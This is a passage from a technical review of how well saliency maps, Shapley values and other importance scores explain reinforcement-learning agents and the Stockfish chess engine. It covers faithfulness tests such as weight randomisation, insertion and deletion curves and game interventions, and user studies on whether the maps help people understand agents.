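| 16.1 | Formula removed, second small network added for easily decided positions |
| 18 | Main network also receives information about threatened pieces |
| 19 | Second network removed, new inputs for pairs of pawns |

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes training the first network to predict the results of moderately deep searches. By the time the developers removed the hand-written evaluation formula, it was useful only for positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided. According to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, removing it lowered playing strength by about 2 Elo points.

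The two evaluations could disagree about who was ahead. In a sample position the developers published in 2021, the formula scored White at −1.00 and the network scored White at +1.54. An explanation of Stockfish 10 may therefore be wrong for a later version, even when both versions play the same move.

#### Why the network's gradient does not explain the move

A chess engine's neural evaluation may allow gradient-based attribution, but it is only one part of the engine, and rounding and clipping can interfere with its gradients. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes a network that calculated entirely in whole numbers. Each hidden unit divided its total by 64, rounded down, and limited the result to between 0 and 127, so totals of 6,400 and 6,450 both became 100. An explainer could avoid the rounding by using the unrounded version from training, but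 would then be explaining a slightly different network.

The inputs were also either 0 or 1. For example, one input might be 1 when a white knight is on f3 and the white king is on g1, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures the effect of changing that input by a small fraction, but no chess position corresponds to a fractional value.

The larger obstacle is the search. In an invented example, the engine can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The network gives the resulting positions these values:

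| Move | First reply | Second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The opponent picks the reply that is worse for the engine, so the engine chooses A, with a value of 1. This calculation uses only the four later positions, so the network's gradient at the current position is irrelevant to it. Of those four positions, only the one after the second reply to A affects the engine's final value when its own value changes slightly. B would become the better move, however, if the value of its first reply rose above 1.

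Alpha-beta pruning would discard B without examining the second reply, because the first reply already shows that B is worth at most 0.5. A real search prunes a vast number of moves this way, and Stockfish also drops unpromising moves that it has not proved to be worse. The FAQ estimates that version 15.1, searching 50 half-moves deep, considers only about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 available moves at each step. Altering the position can change which lines the engine prunes.

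The search also uses information that doesn't come from the network. Stockfish 18 adjusts the network's evaluations according to patterns it finds during the search. If a current version played the queen sacrifice described above, the decisive line would end in checkmate. The value of that final position comes from the rules of chess, so the network's gradient would not show why the engine chose the move.

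Perturbing the network alone has the same limitation. In 2021, Stockfish's developers added piece values to the output of its `eval` command (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, 2021). To calculate a piece's value, the command removes the piece, evaluates the position without a search, and puts the piece back. In the sample position, White's queen was worth 12.4 pawns and Black's 5.04, while one black pawn had a value of 0.12 in White's favour. These values help explain the network's evaluation of the current position, but not the engine's next move.

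Scoring a piece by removing it and rerunning the whole engine takes the search into account, however the engine is built. The method can also be used to compare engines that work differently. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Spinnato found that a white rook scored 0.41 and the black queen −0.30 with Stockfish. With Leela, which has a larger neural network and a different search method, they scored 0.35 and −0.35.

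## Do the scores reflect what the policy uses?

An importance score is faithful if it matches what the policy's output depends on, and plausible if it matches what a person would expect the policy to use. A score can be faithful but seem implausible. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps of one agent often highlight the game score on the screen. A human player has little reason to look there, so the map seems implausible, but it is faithful if the network's output depends on those digits.

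*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that determine the right answer from the features that influence the model. Faithfulness concerns only the second group, so a faithful method must report a misleading cue if the model relies on it. By this standard, some tests in earlier sections, such as the comparison of SARFA maps with chess experts' markings, measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

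*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a testable definition of faithfulness. Scores are faithful if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered such changes. A map can therefore be faithful for blurring but not for recolouring.

Researchers mainly use four kinds of test:

| Test | Procedure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
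|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | Train an agent to rely on a known feature and look for it in the map | The method can find a feature of that kind | Whether it finds less obvious features |
| Randomised weights | Scramble the network's weights and compute the map again | The map depends on what the network learned | Whether the map is correct |
| Insertion or deletion | Reveal or hide features in order of their scores | The order matches the effects of that change | The effects of other changes |
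| Intervention on the game | Change the game itself and observe the agent | A claim about the agent's behaviour holds | Whether the map or its reader was wrong if the claim fails |

### A planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues trained two groups of agents to predict a strong expert agent's choices from game frames. In the first group's frames, a few "hint pixels" at the top encoded the expert's most likely action. The control group had the same training, but its hint pixels had random values. After three million frames, all the agents had average rewards at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

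The blur maps clearly differed between the two groups in all three games. They highlighted the hint pixels for agents with informative hints, and the game for the controls. The controls also had hint pixels in the same place, so a method that simply highlights bright spots would have marked the hints for both groups. The difference must therefore come from what the networks had learned.

This is strong evidence that blur maps can reveal a blatant shortcut. But the hint pixels were easy to find because they stayed in one place and were enough on their own to determine the action. A feature that matters only in combination with others would be harder to find.

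The experiment also doesn't verify the rest of the map. In some frames, the maps of agents with informative hints highlighted the ball too. The agents may have used both the hint and the ball, or the maps may have highlighted the ball even though the agents didn't use it. Moving the ball while keeping the hint fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

### Randomised weights

A map that outlines the objects in the frame can look convincing regardless of what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by replacing the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and computing a new map at each step. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned. Guided backpropagation failed this check, and Adebayo and colleagues likened it to an edge detector, which finds outlines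 without training.

Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for reinforcement learning. Their best evidence comes from an agent that could not learn. Its guided backpropagation map was blank, and maps computed from each layer showed that a recurrent layer was faulty. The maps therefore depend on the weights to some extent. But the blank map does not refute the objection, because a dead layer blocks every signal, whereas random weights still let signals through.

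#### The check on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied the check to perturbation-based maps, which they believe nobody had done before for any kind of model. They tested occlusion, local blur, SARFA, RISE and LIME on agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. For 1,000 frames from each game, they compared the maps before and after randomisation by pixel ranking, local structure and edge directions. They also compared each original map with an inverted copy of the new map, so that a change of sign alone would not count as a difference.

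Most of the methods passed, with results similar to those of the best gradient-based methods in the classifier study. LIME's maps kept similar edges, but this is harmless because LIME uses the same superpixels before and after randomisation, so the borders between them stay in place whatever the scores are.

Local blur was the main exception, as its maps changed relatively little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Huber and colleagues found that replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

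A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that hiding a patch changes the last hidden layer by a vector $\delta$, and that the output layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$ to give the change in the logits. The blur score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\lVert W\delta \rVert^2$$

If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the expected score for $n$ actions is

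$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{1}{2}\,n s^2 \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

On average, the random layer therefore ranks patches by how much they change the hidden layer's activations. If the trained layer produces roughly the same ranking, the map barely changes. Scoring only the chosen action keeps the sign and depends on a single row of weights, so a new random row is more likely to change the ranking.

A map can pass the check and still be wrong. A method that ranked every feature in reverse order would pass, because its maps would still depend on the weights. Similar maps for the trained and random networks are not always a fault either. A random network may also react strongly to a white ball on a black background, and a faithful map would then highlight the ball for both networks.

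### Revealing and hiding features

Insertion and deletion curves test how well the scores rank features. The insertion test, used earlier to compare black and grey patches, starts with a hidden frame and uncovers the highest-scoring features first, so a good ranking gives a large area under the curve. The deletion test hides those features first, so a good ranking gives a small area.

Suppose the ball contributes 0.6 to an output of 1, the paddle 0.3, the bricks 0.1 and the background nothing. Revealing them in that order gives outputs of 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1. With straight lines between these points and a total width of 1, the area under the lines is 0.75. The opposite order gives 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, with an area of 0.25.

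The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a map with scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 would have the same curve as one with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

The two tests can also give conflicting results. In the earlier road example, either the right line or the yellow line alone was enough for an output of 1. A map that highlights only the right line scores perfectly on insertion, because revealing that line restores the full output. On deletion, the output stays at 1 until the yellow line is hidden too, and the map ranks the yellow line no higher than the sky, so the test may hide the sky first.

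*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists these among several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. Another measure checks completeness, but it cannot test integrated gradients or Shapley values because they always have this property.

#### Results for the Atari agents

Huber and colleagues used insertion but not deletion, because they considered deletion too similar to how perturbation-based methods compute their scores. They revealed each 84-by-84-pixel frame 84 pixels at a time. The hidden pixels were black in one version and random noise in another.

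They also measured two outputs. They used the Q-value, divided by its value for the complete frame, to test whether a map shows what affects the value of the situation, and the advantage to test whether it shows what affects the choice of action. The table gives the best of the five methods in each test, with the result for a random map in brackets.

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
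|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion, 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA, 1.70 (0.06) | RISE, 1.10 (0.85) | RISE, −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME, 7.48 (2.13) | LIME, 0.71 (0.07) | LIME, −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE, 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion, 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA, 1.22 (0.16) | RISE, 0.92 (0.88) | Local blur, 0.38 (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME, 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA, 0.59 (0.13) | RISE, −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME, 0.87 (0.89) |

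SARFA was best for the advantage on black in three of the four games, which fits its purpose of explaining the choice of action. Occlusion did well for Q-values on black. The comparison favored LIME because the researchers tested it with three ways of dividing the image, and the table shows the best result.

The results on noise are much weaker. In two games, no method beat a random map for the advantage. But these results come from maps made mostly with black patches or blurs. When Huber and colleagues made SARFA maps with blurring, SARFA's result for the advantage on noise rose from −0.74 to 1.12 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 0.20 to 0.73 in Frostbite, while its results on black fell to about the level of a random map. A method can therefore score well partly because the changes it makes to the input resemble those in the test.

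Some of the high scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, and random maps on black scored about 0.5 in three games, which suggests that the area under the curve is an average over the steps. If so, a score of 3.08 means that partly hidden frames averaged about three times the Q-value of the complete frame. A map can then score highly by producing frames with inflated Q-values, not just by quickly restoring the original Q-value.

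The tuning also favours the methods to some extent. Huber and colleagues chose each method's settings by its insertion results on ten varied frames, which came from the same play they used for the final test. They had no separate test set because the agents' play is not divided into training and test data.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025), which covers models in general, argues from theory and examples that the ranking of methods in deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to the baseline, the value that replaces hidden features. A result such as "SARFA beats occlusion" is therefore incomplete without the baseline and the output that the test used.

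### Changing the game

Researchers usually go beyond the claim that certain pixels affect an output and infer the policy's strategy from the map, such as aiming at a gap in a wall. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined how often researchers test such claims, then tested three themselves.

A search of 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

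In one of these experiments, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent ignored the pellet. In another, a Space Invaders agent kept shooting from the left even after the researchers had inverted the enemy formation, and it failed to clear the enemies. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. The researchers watched more games and found that suffocation was the main cause of death. All three checks supported the original claims, but they are weak evidence for the other 43.

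Some claims were too vague to test. One paper said its agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove such a misunderstanding. They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

For their own tests, they used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers change the game's internal state. The game then draws a frame consistent with the new state, with no blurs or patches. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and Amidar, and made gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

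#### The tunnel in Breakout

A saliency map of the Breakout agent strongly highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers then shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel but kept it intact. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. It also differed from the original when they moved or mirrored the ball and paddle along with the bricks. The presence of a tunnel therefore could not explain the highlight on its own.

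#### The displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers suspected the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. They altered the displayed score in four ways over the first 1,000 steps of play, with 50 runs for each. Rewards fell by different amounts, mostly because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed much the same pattern as before.

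They then calculated the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Local blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not reported |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
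| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even a correlation of 0.286 would account for only about 8% of the variation. The paper's text describes the correlations for object masking as statistically insignificant in all but one case, but in its table only the fixed score is insignificant. The significance values are also doubtful, since they match a calculation that treats the 1,000 successive steps as independent. The main finding, that the relationship is weak, does not depend on them.

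#### Distance from enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed to be more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. The researchers measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer and farther away. With object masking, the correlations between distance and saliency after these moves were between −0.063 and 0.039, so distance had almost no effect on saliency.

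With local blur, closer enemies were somewhat more salient in recorded play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32 across all five enemies. After the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.126 to 0.132, and only one was statistically significant. The paper describes the recorded relationship as absent, but its correlations show a modest one that mostly disappeared under intervention. This supports intervening, because recorded play alone would have suggested that distance mattered.

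### Are saliency maps only exploratory?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest ideas about an agent but cannot establish explanations by themselves. Their survey and experiments support this as a rule for researchers, but are weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful.

The tunnel test assumes that the policy should treat a tunnel the same way wherever it is. A trained network may not, especially if it has usually dug its tunnels on one side. In that case, a saliency map that changes when the tunnel is moved would correctly reflect a change in the network's response. The researchers could have checked whether the agent still aimed at the moved tunnel, but the reported test measured only saliency. The test shows that the agent had not learned a general concept of tunnels, or at least that the original map was poor evidence for one.

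The score test arguably supports the maps. They highlighted the displayed score, and altering the score damaged the agent's play, so the policy evidently depended on it. Constant saliency is also consistent with changed behaviour. If a logit contains the term $0.5s$, where $s$ is the displayed score, the term's derivative with respect to $s$ is always 0.5. Altering $s$ changes the logit, and perhaps the action, without changing the gradient saliency. A saliency map shows how strongly an output reacts to a feature, but it doesn't show what the agent will do when that feature changes.

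In the distance test, the measured saliency did not follow distance the way people had thought from looking at the maps. The test did not address whether the agent avoided enemies better when they were close.

#### Later replies

Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism and added tests of behaviour. For example, the CoinRun experiment described earlier edited the network to ignore an object, and the Duckietown experiment removed lines from the road.

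Beylier and colleagues cite the survey's finding and designed their method in response to it. The method tracks the saliency of each object through training on the same set of frames, so any change in the totals must come from the weights. This addresses the suspicion that a map only traces edges, because the edges in the frames stay the same.

Their recoloured-brick experiment is the most direct answer, because it confirmed a weakness that the maps had indicated. But their summary scores come from about 50 frames in which every chosen object is present and none overlap, so they may exclude collisions and other crowded moments, which can decide a game. The results are better evidence for comparing groups of agents than for explaining a single action.

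### Inputs the policy never met

All perturbation-based scores depend on how the policy responds to altered inputs. A grey square, a blurred ball or an impossible combination of sensor readings can make an input off-distribution, meaning unlike those the policy was trained on. The score still correctly measures the effect of that particular change, but it may not show how the policy uses the feature in normal operation.

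In the Atari benchmark, Huber and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the smallest possible one was 1, so no true return could be negative. Yet some agents gave strongly negative Q-values to fully hidden frames. A score that compares a real frame with a heavily altered one may include these errors.

Shapley values with marginal fill-in have the same weakness, because they mix values from different moments. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) warns that this also makes them easy to manipulate. A dishonest developer could build a policy of the form

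$$f(o) = \begin{cases} g(o) & \text{if } o \text{ looks like a real observation} \\ d(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g$ is the rule the policy actually follows and $d$ is a decoy. Most of the altered inputs would go to the decoy, so the scores would largely describe a rule that never controls the agent. The paper reports that conditional fill-in can also be open to manipulation, and that it breaks some natural requirements for Shapley values.

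#### Possible repairs

Researchers can reduce the problem with conditional fill-in, as Beechey and Şimşek do. For continuous actions, Beechey and colleagues prove that averaging the policy's action over visited states that match the known features gives the best approximation, under squared error, from those features alone. They did not demonstrate this on an example because that would have required estimating how often the agent visits each region of a continuous state space.

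Another fix is to train the policy on masked inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does this for text, so that a hidden word is no longer an unfamiliar input. The same approach could apply to an agent's observations, but it requires access to training and may change how the policy behaves.

Editing the environment, as ToyBox does, avoids impossible frames. It needs a simulator that allows such edits, and the agent may never have seen a state that is possible under the game's rules, as with the moved tunnel.

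### Small changes and large ones

Plain gradients avoid altered inputs, but a derivative predicts the effect of a very small change, and people usually want to know the effect of a large one, such as removing an object. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes this as a failure of the score to match the change the user has in mind.

In the saturated policy from the section on gradients, the derivative predicts that removing the pole's lean would lower the output by about 0.03, but the output actually falls by 0.995.

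Integrated gradients match the effect of the large change much better, but they rely on intermediate inputs that may be off-distribution. A user can check any gradient method by making a few realistic changes to the input and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones. If they match for changes of the size that matters, the user can trust the scores for those changes.

### Do gradients and perturbations agree?

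If two methods rank the features the same way, the ranking is less likely to be an accident of one method. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, by Bezold and colleagues, compares gradients and SHAP values on the same policies. The policies control air compressors in a simulation based on measurements from a factory. The observation contains the air pressure, a forecast of demand over the next few seconds and the current level of each compressor.

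The researchers tested four set-ups, one with a single compressor and three with three compressors. They averaged the absolute gradients over 800 states. They computed SHAP values for 120 states, using another 1,024 as the background data for the baseline values.

Both methods ranked pressure first in every set-up, and usually put the first forecast value second. They disagreed in the set-up with three compressors and three forecast values, where SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked that forecast value above all the compressor levels. The researchers suggest that interactions between features may have raised the compressor levels' SHAP values.

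The gradients also gave pressure a larger lead than SHAP did. Differences in the range of the inputs could explain part of this. If the output is a weighted sum of independent features,

$$f(o) = \sum_i w_i o_i$$

the gradient score of a feature is $|w_i|$. Its average absolute SHAP value is $|w_i|$ multiplied by the feature's average distance from its mean. Pressure varied between about −0.3 and 0.3 after scaling, while the forecast seems to have ranged from 0 to 1. With evenly spread values, the average distances are 0.15 and 0.25. A tenfold lead for pressure in the gradients would then shrink to a sixfold lead in SHAP.

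The agreement between the two methods is useful evidence about the two leading features, but the researchers generated the states at random instead of taking them from the factory's records. Some of these states may never occur in operation, and any resulting error would affect both methods. The scores also do not cover the policy network's memory layer.

Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP values for an agent trained for only five iterations. The level of one compressor ranked first, ahead of pressure and the forecast. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that scores are meaningful only once the agent has learned sensible control. This confuses faithfulness with plausibility. A poor agent may depend on the wrong input, and a faithful score should reflect that. Such a score could help a developer understand why the agent performs badly.

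Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods can agree on the most important sensor in a small control task but differ when an object in a game changes. In the Amidar experiments, for the same type of change to the displayed score, gradient saliency had a weak positive correlation with the change in reward, while blur saliency had almost none or a slightly negative one.

### Benchmarks and newer tests

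*XRL-Bench* (2024) provides a common set of tools for testing explanations of reinforcement learning agents. Two of its measures replace either the high-scoring or the low-scoring features with filler values and record how much the output changes. The change should be large when important features are replaced and small when unimportant ones are. Another two measures make smaller changes to the features. A shared benchmark makes results easier to compare, but using filler values makes them depend on the baseline again.

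*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tests policies that plan delivery routes by choosing one stop after another. Altering the stop with the highest gradient score changed the policy's decision in 47% to 52% of steps. This rate differed by at most 0.02 between gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (the backward method on which DeepSHAP builds), yet the three methods highlighted different types of feature. Two attribution maps can therefore perform equally well on a deletion test and still support different explanations.

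The study also compared trained networks with randomised ones. For one type of network, altering the top-ranked stop changed the decision in 49% of steps after training and 12% with random weights. For another, the figures were 47% and 27%. The check by Adebayo and colleagues instead compares the maps themselves. A trained policy may react more strongly to any change, so the higher rates after training are only indirect evidence that the ranking is good.

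*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) extends deletion and insertion from single decisions to whole tasks, using robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. Researchers hid the parts of the input that a method ranked highest, restarted the robot from the same position, and recorded whether it still completed the task. This captures delayed effects, such as a slight error in an early movement that later makes the robot miss an object.

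The paper's method scored 0.810 on deletion, where higher means a greater loss of success, and a method that measured only the immediate change in action scored 0.670. For insertion, the scores were 0.104 and 0.030, and both differences were statistically reliable. But the paper's method also computes its scores from complete runs of the task, so the test measures the kind of effect the method was built to find. The immediate-action scores may still be the better guide to why the robot made a particular movement.

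The low insertion scores also show that the robot rarely succeeded with only the highlighted parts of the input, whichever method had chosen them. *IMPACT-VLA* therefore uses these scores only to compare methods, not as evidence that any method found everything the policy needs.

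## Do the scores help people understand and debug agents?

A faithful score is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Five studies from 2018 to 2021 tested this by showing importance maps to volunteers. The agents played simple games or chess, so the results may not carry over to newer and more complex agents.

### Choosing the sounder agent

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two Breakout agents from their hint-pixel experiment, one that relied on the hints and a control that could not. The students first watched plain videos of both agents, whose play looked almost the same, and then the same videos with blur maps. After each viewing, they judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

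| Viewing | Control agent | Agent using hints | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18. The paper reports no significance test, and the totals are not enough to compute one because the result depends on how many students changed their minds. If seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, chance would produce such an uneven split about 2% of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, chance would do so about 9% of the time.

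Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain could come from watching twice, or from guessing that the researchers expected a new answer. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much of the gain came without the maps. The students' comments are evidence that the maps helped, since the students generally said they switched because the first agent attended to "the green dots", meaning the hint pixels. But the survey covered only one pair of agents, and the shortcut was easy to spot.

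The students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the agent using hints, 67.7% named the ball after the plain video, but after seeing the maps, 67.7% named its shortcut, the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, probably because its maps highlighted the paddle and the bricks as well as the ball.

A person choosing between agents cannot watch every frame, so Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, added saliency maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation to strategy summaries, which show an agent's behaviour in a few selected situations. They tested whether participants understood the agents, could identify the better one and found the explanations satisfying. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning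 Agents* (2022), reports that the maps were lacking as explanations of single decisions and replaces them with reward decomposition, which splits the expected return by type of reward.

### Predicting the next action

Iyer and colleagues tested their object-masking maps on 40 participants. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip of a Ms. Pac-Man agent and judged whether three maps came from that clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so reading the maps took some practice.

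In the second task, the clip stopped just before the agent chose a direction. Half the participants then saw three screenshots, and the other half saw the three matching maps. The map group predicted the next move correctly 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which was not a significant difference. Iyer and colleagues note that the maps left out the walls and the identity of the objects, and conclude that the two formats offer different but equally useful information. A third group that saw both formats could have tested that conclusion.

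In one trial, the agent could go left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. It went down, as 60% of the map group expected, but 75% of the screenshot group expected it to go left. The maps had an advantage in two of the ten trials and the screenshots in one. None of these three differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons, but an overall test showed that the better format varied between trials.

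Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared maps with another kind of explanation. They built a small strategy game in which an agent controls a tank and must attack one of four areas at each decision. Separate networks estimate the return from six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and the agent adds them up:

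$$Q(o, a) = \sum_c Q_c(o, a)$$

Reward bars display each $Q_c$ for each possible attack. The maps show how much a bar changes when the researchers alter an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%.

The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. Each of four groups saw something different: the maps, the reward bars, both or neither. Participants predicted each of 14 attacks before seeing its explanation, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations.

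Accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve over time in any group. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants with both tried to account for everything they had seen. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. At another decision, where the agent's own health was crucial, everyone who saw only the reward bars was wrong. Some participants who saw both explanations learned from the maps that the agent's health was crucial, but no group did better than random guessing.

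### Describing how the agent works

After the last decision, the participants described the agent's method in writing. The researchers scored the descriptions against four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score and prefers to attack enemies. The group that saw both maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without maps, scored higher than the rest (p = 0.012). The corresponding difference for maps was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

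The reward bars and the maps may have helped people notice different things. All eight participants who realised that the agent greatly overestimated the risk of harming its own side had seen the reward bars. Of the fifteen who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen the maps. The evidence that the maps helped is weak, because if half of all participants saw them, ten or more of the fifteen would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

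*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same experiment in more detail, so it does not independently confirm the first paper's findings. It also reports that participants who saw reward bars, with or without maps, rated the task significantly more mentally demanding than those who saw only maps, by about half a standard deviation. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

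The number of maps may explain this. A single decision could produce 120 maps, because each of the four possible attacks had six reward bars and each bar had five maps.

The tutorial may also have affected how people read the maps. It compared them to where "the eyeballs of the AI fall", but the maps showed how much altering an object changed a predicted reward. A participant who took the comparison literally might conclude that the agent had not seen a dark object, when altering that object had just changed the predicted reward very little.

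### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map made by one of three scoring rules.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Squared-change rule from local blur | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object-masking rule | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

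The paper reports no significance test. If the 600 answers were evenly divided among the conditions, SARFA's lead of 15.7 percentage points over no map would be about 2.9 standard errors. This calculation treats all answers as independent, although answers from the same player or about the same puzzle are likely to be related.

The paper's text describes the object-masking maps as "marginally better" than no map, but in the table players solved less than half as many puzzles with them as with no map. The introduction claims that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and reduced the time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither number follows from the table. SARFA's lead over no map doesn't depend on the disputed 24.60%, but these errors are a reason to treat the whole table with caution.

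If the table is right, a poor map can be worse than no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the squared-change maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the solution.

The study tested the maps as hints more than as explanations. The engine's move was presumably the puzzle's solution, so a map that highlighted the pieces involved would help a player find it. The player could succeed without learning anything about how the engine works. To test understanding, researchers could show players the engine's move and ask what the engine would play if a given piece were missing.

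#### The pieces that experts marked

Puri and colleagues also built a dataset of 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important to the move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA matched these markings better than the other two rules. Its result was 0.92, which is roughly the probability that it scores a marked piece higher than an unmarked one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The result stayed at 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unmarked piece from each position.

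Agreement with the experts measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the experts did not examine the engine's calculations. If the engine chose the move because of a line of play the experts had not considered, a faithful map would highlight pieces they had not marked and score lower. A program that copied the experts' markings without querying the engine would get a perfect score.

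The result may also be slightly too favourable, because the researchers used the same puzzles to compare versions of the SARFA formula.

### Gradient maps or perturbation maps?

None of the five studies compared how well gradient maps and perturbation maps help people. Greydanus et al., Iyer et al., Anderson et al. and Puri et al. all used perturbation maps, and Puri et al. compared three perturbation rules. Huber, Weitz et al. used layer-wise relevance propagation. The studies' tasks differed too much to compare their results.

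Claims that perturbation maps are easier to read rest on researchers' own judgements of example frames. For instance, Iyer and colleagues show a Ms. Pac-Man frame in which the gradient map highlights only a vague region, while the perturbation-based object map shows which objects matter. A fair test would show two groups of people the same decisions by the same agent, with a different type of map for each group. It would need to measure whether people's conclusions were correct, because a clearer map could also make them more confident in a wrong conclusion.

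### Finding faults in weak agents

Developers may find the maps more useful because they can investigate a suspicion by checking the code or retraining the agent. Greydanus and colleagues examined agents that never reached human level in three Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents tracked the corridors they had cleared but ignored the ghosts and their own icon. In Frostbite, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform the agent had to jump to next. In Enduro, it highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car.

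The Ms. Pac-Man maps led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it. They suggest that it had too little information to learn that ghosts are dangerous. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the agent also loses future rewards when it is caught. Training a new agent with a penalty for being caught would have tested the explanation, but the paper reports no such experiment. By contrast, Rosynski and colleagues traced a strange map to a wrongly connected layer and could confirm the fault in the code.

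Maps can also raise doubts about a successful agent. A Pong agent won over 95% of its games against the built-in opponent, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the agent prepared this shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence that exploited this predictable opponent. But the blur changes only the current frame, so the agent's memory could already have contained the ball's path. Playing the agent against a different opponent would show whether it depended on the fixed sequence.

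### Following the scores through training

Beylier and colleagues offer a more systematic approach with the object totals that they track through training. Object $j$ receives the score

$$h_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\sum_{k \in K} R_k(o)\, R_j^{(k)}(o)$$

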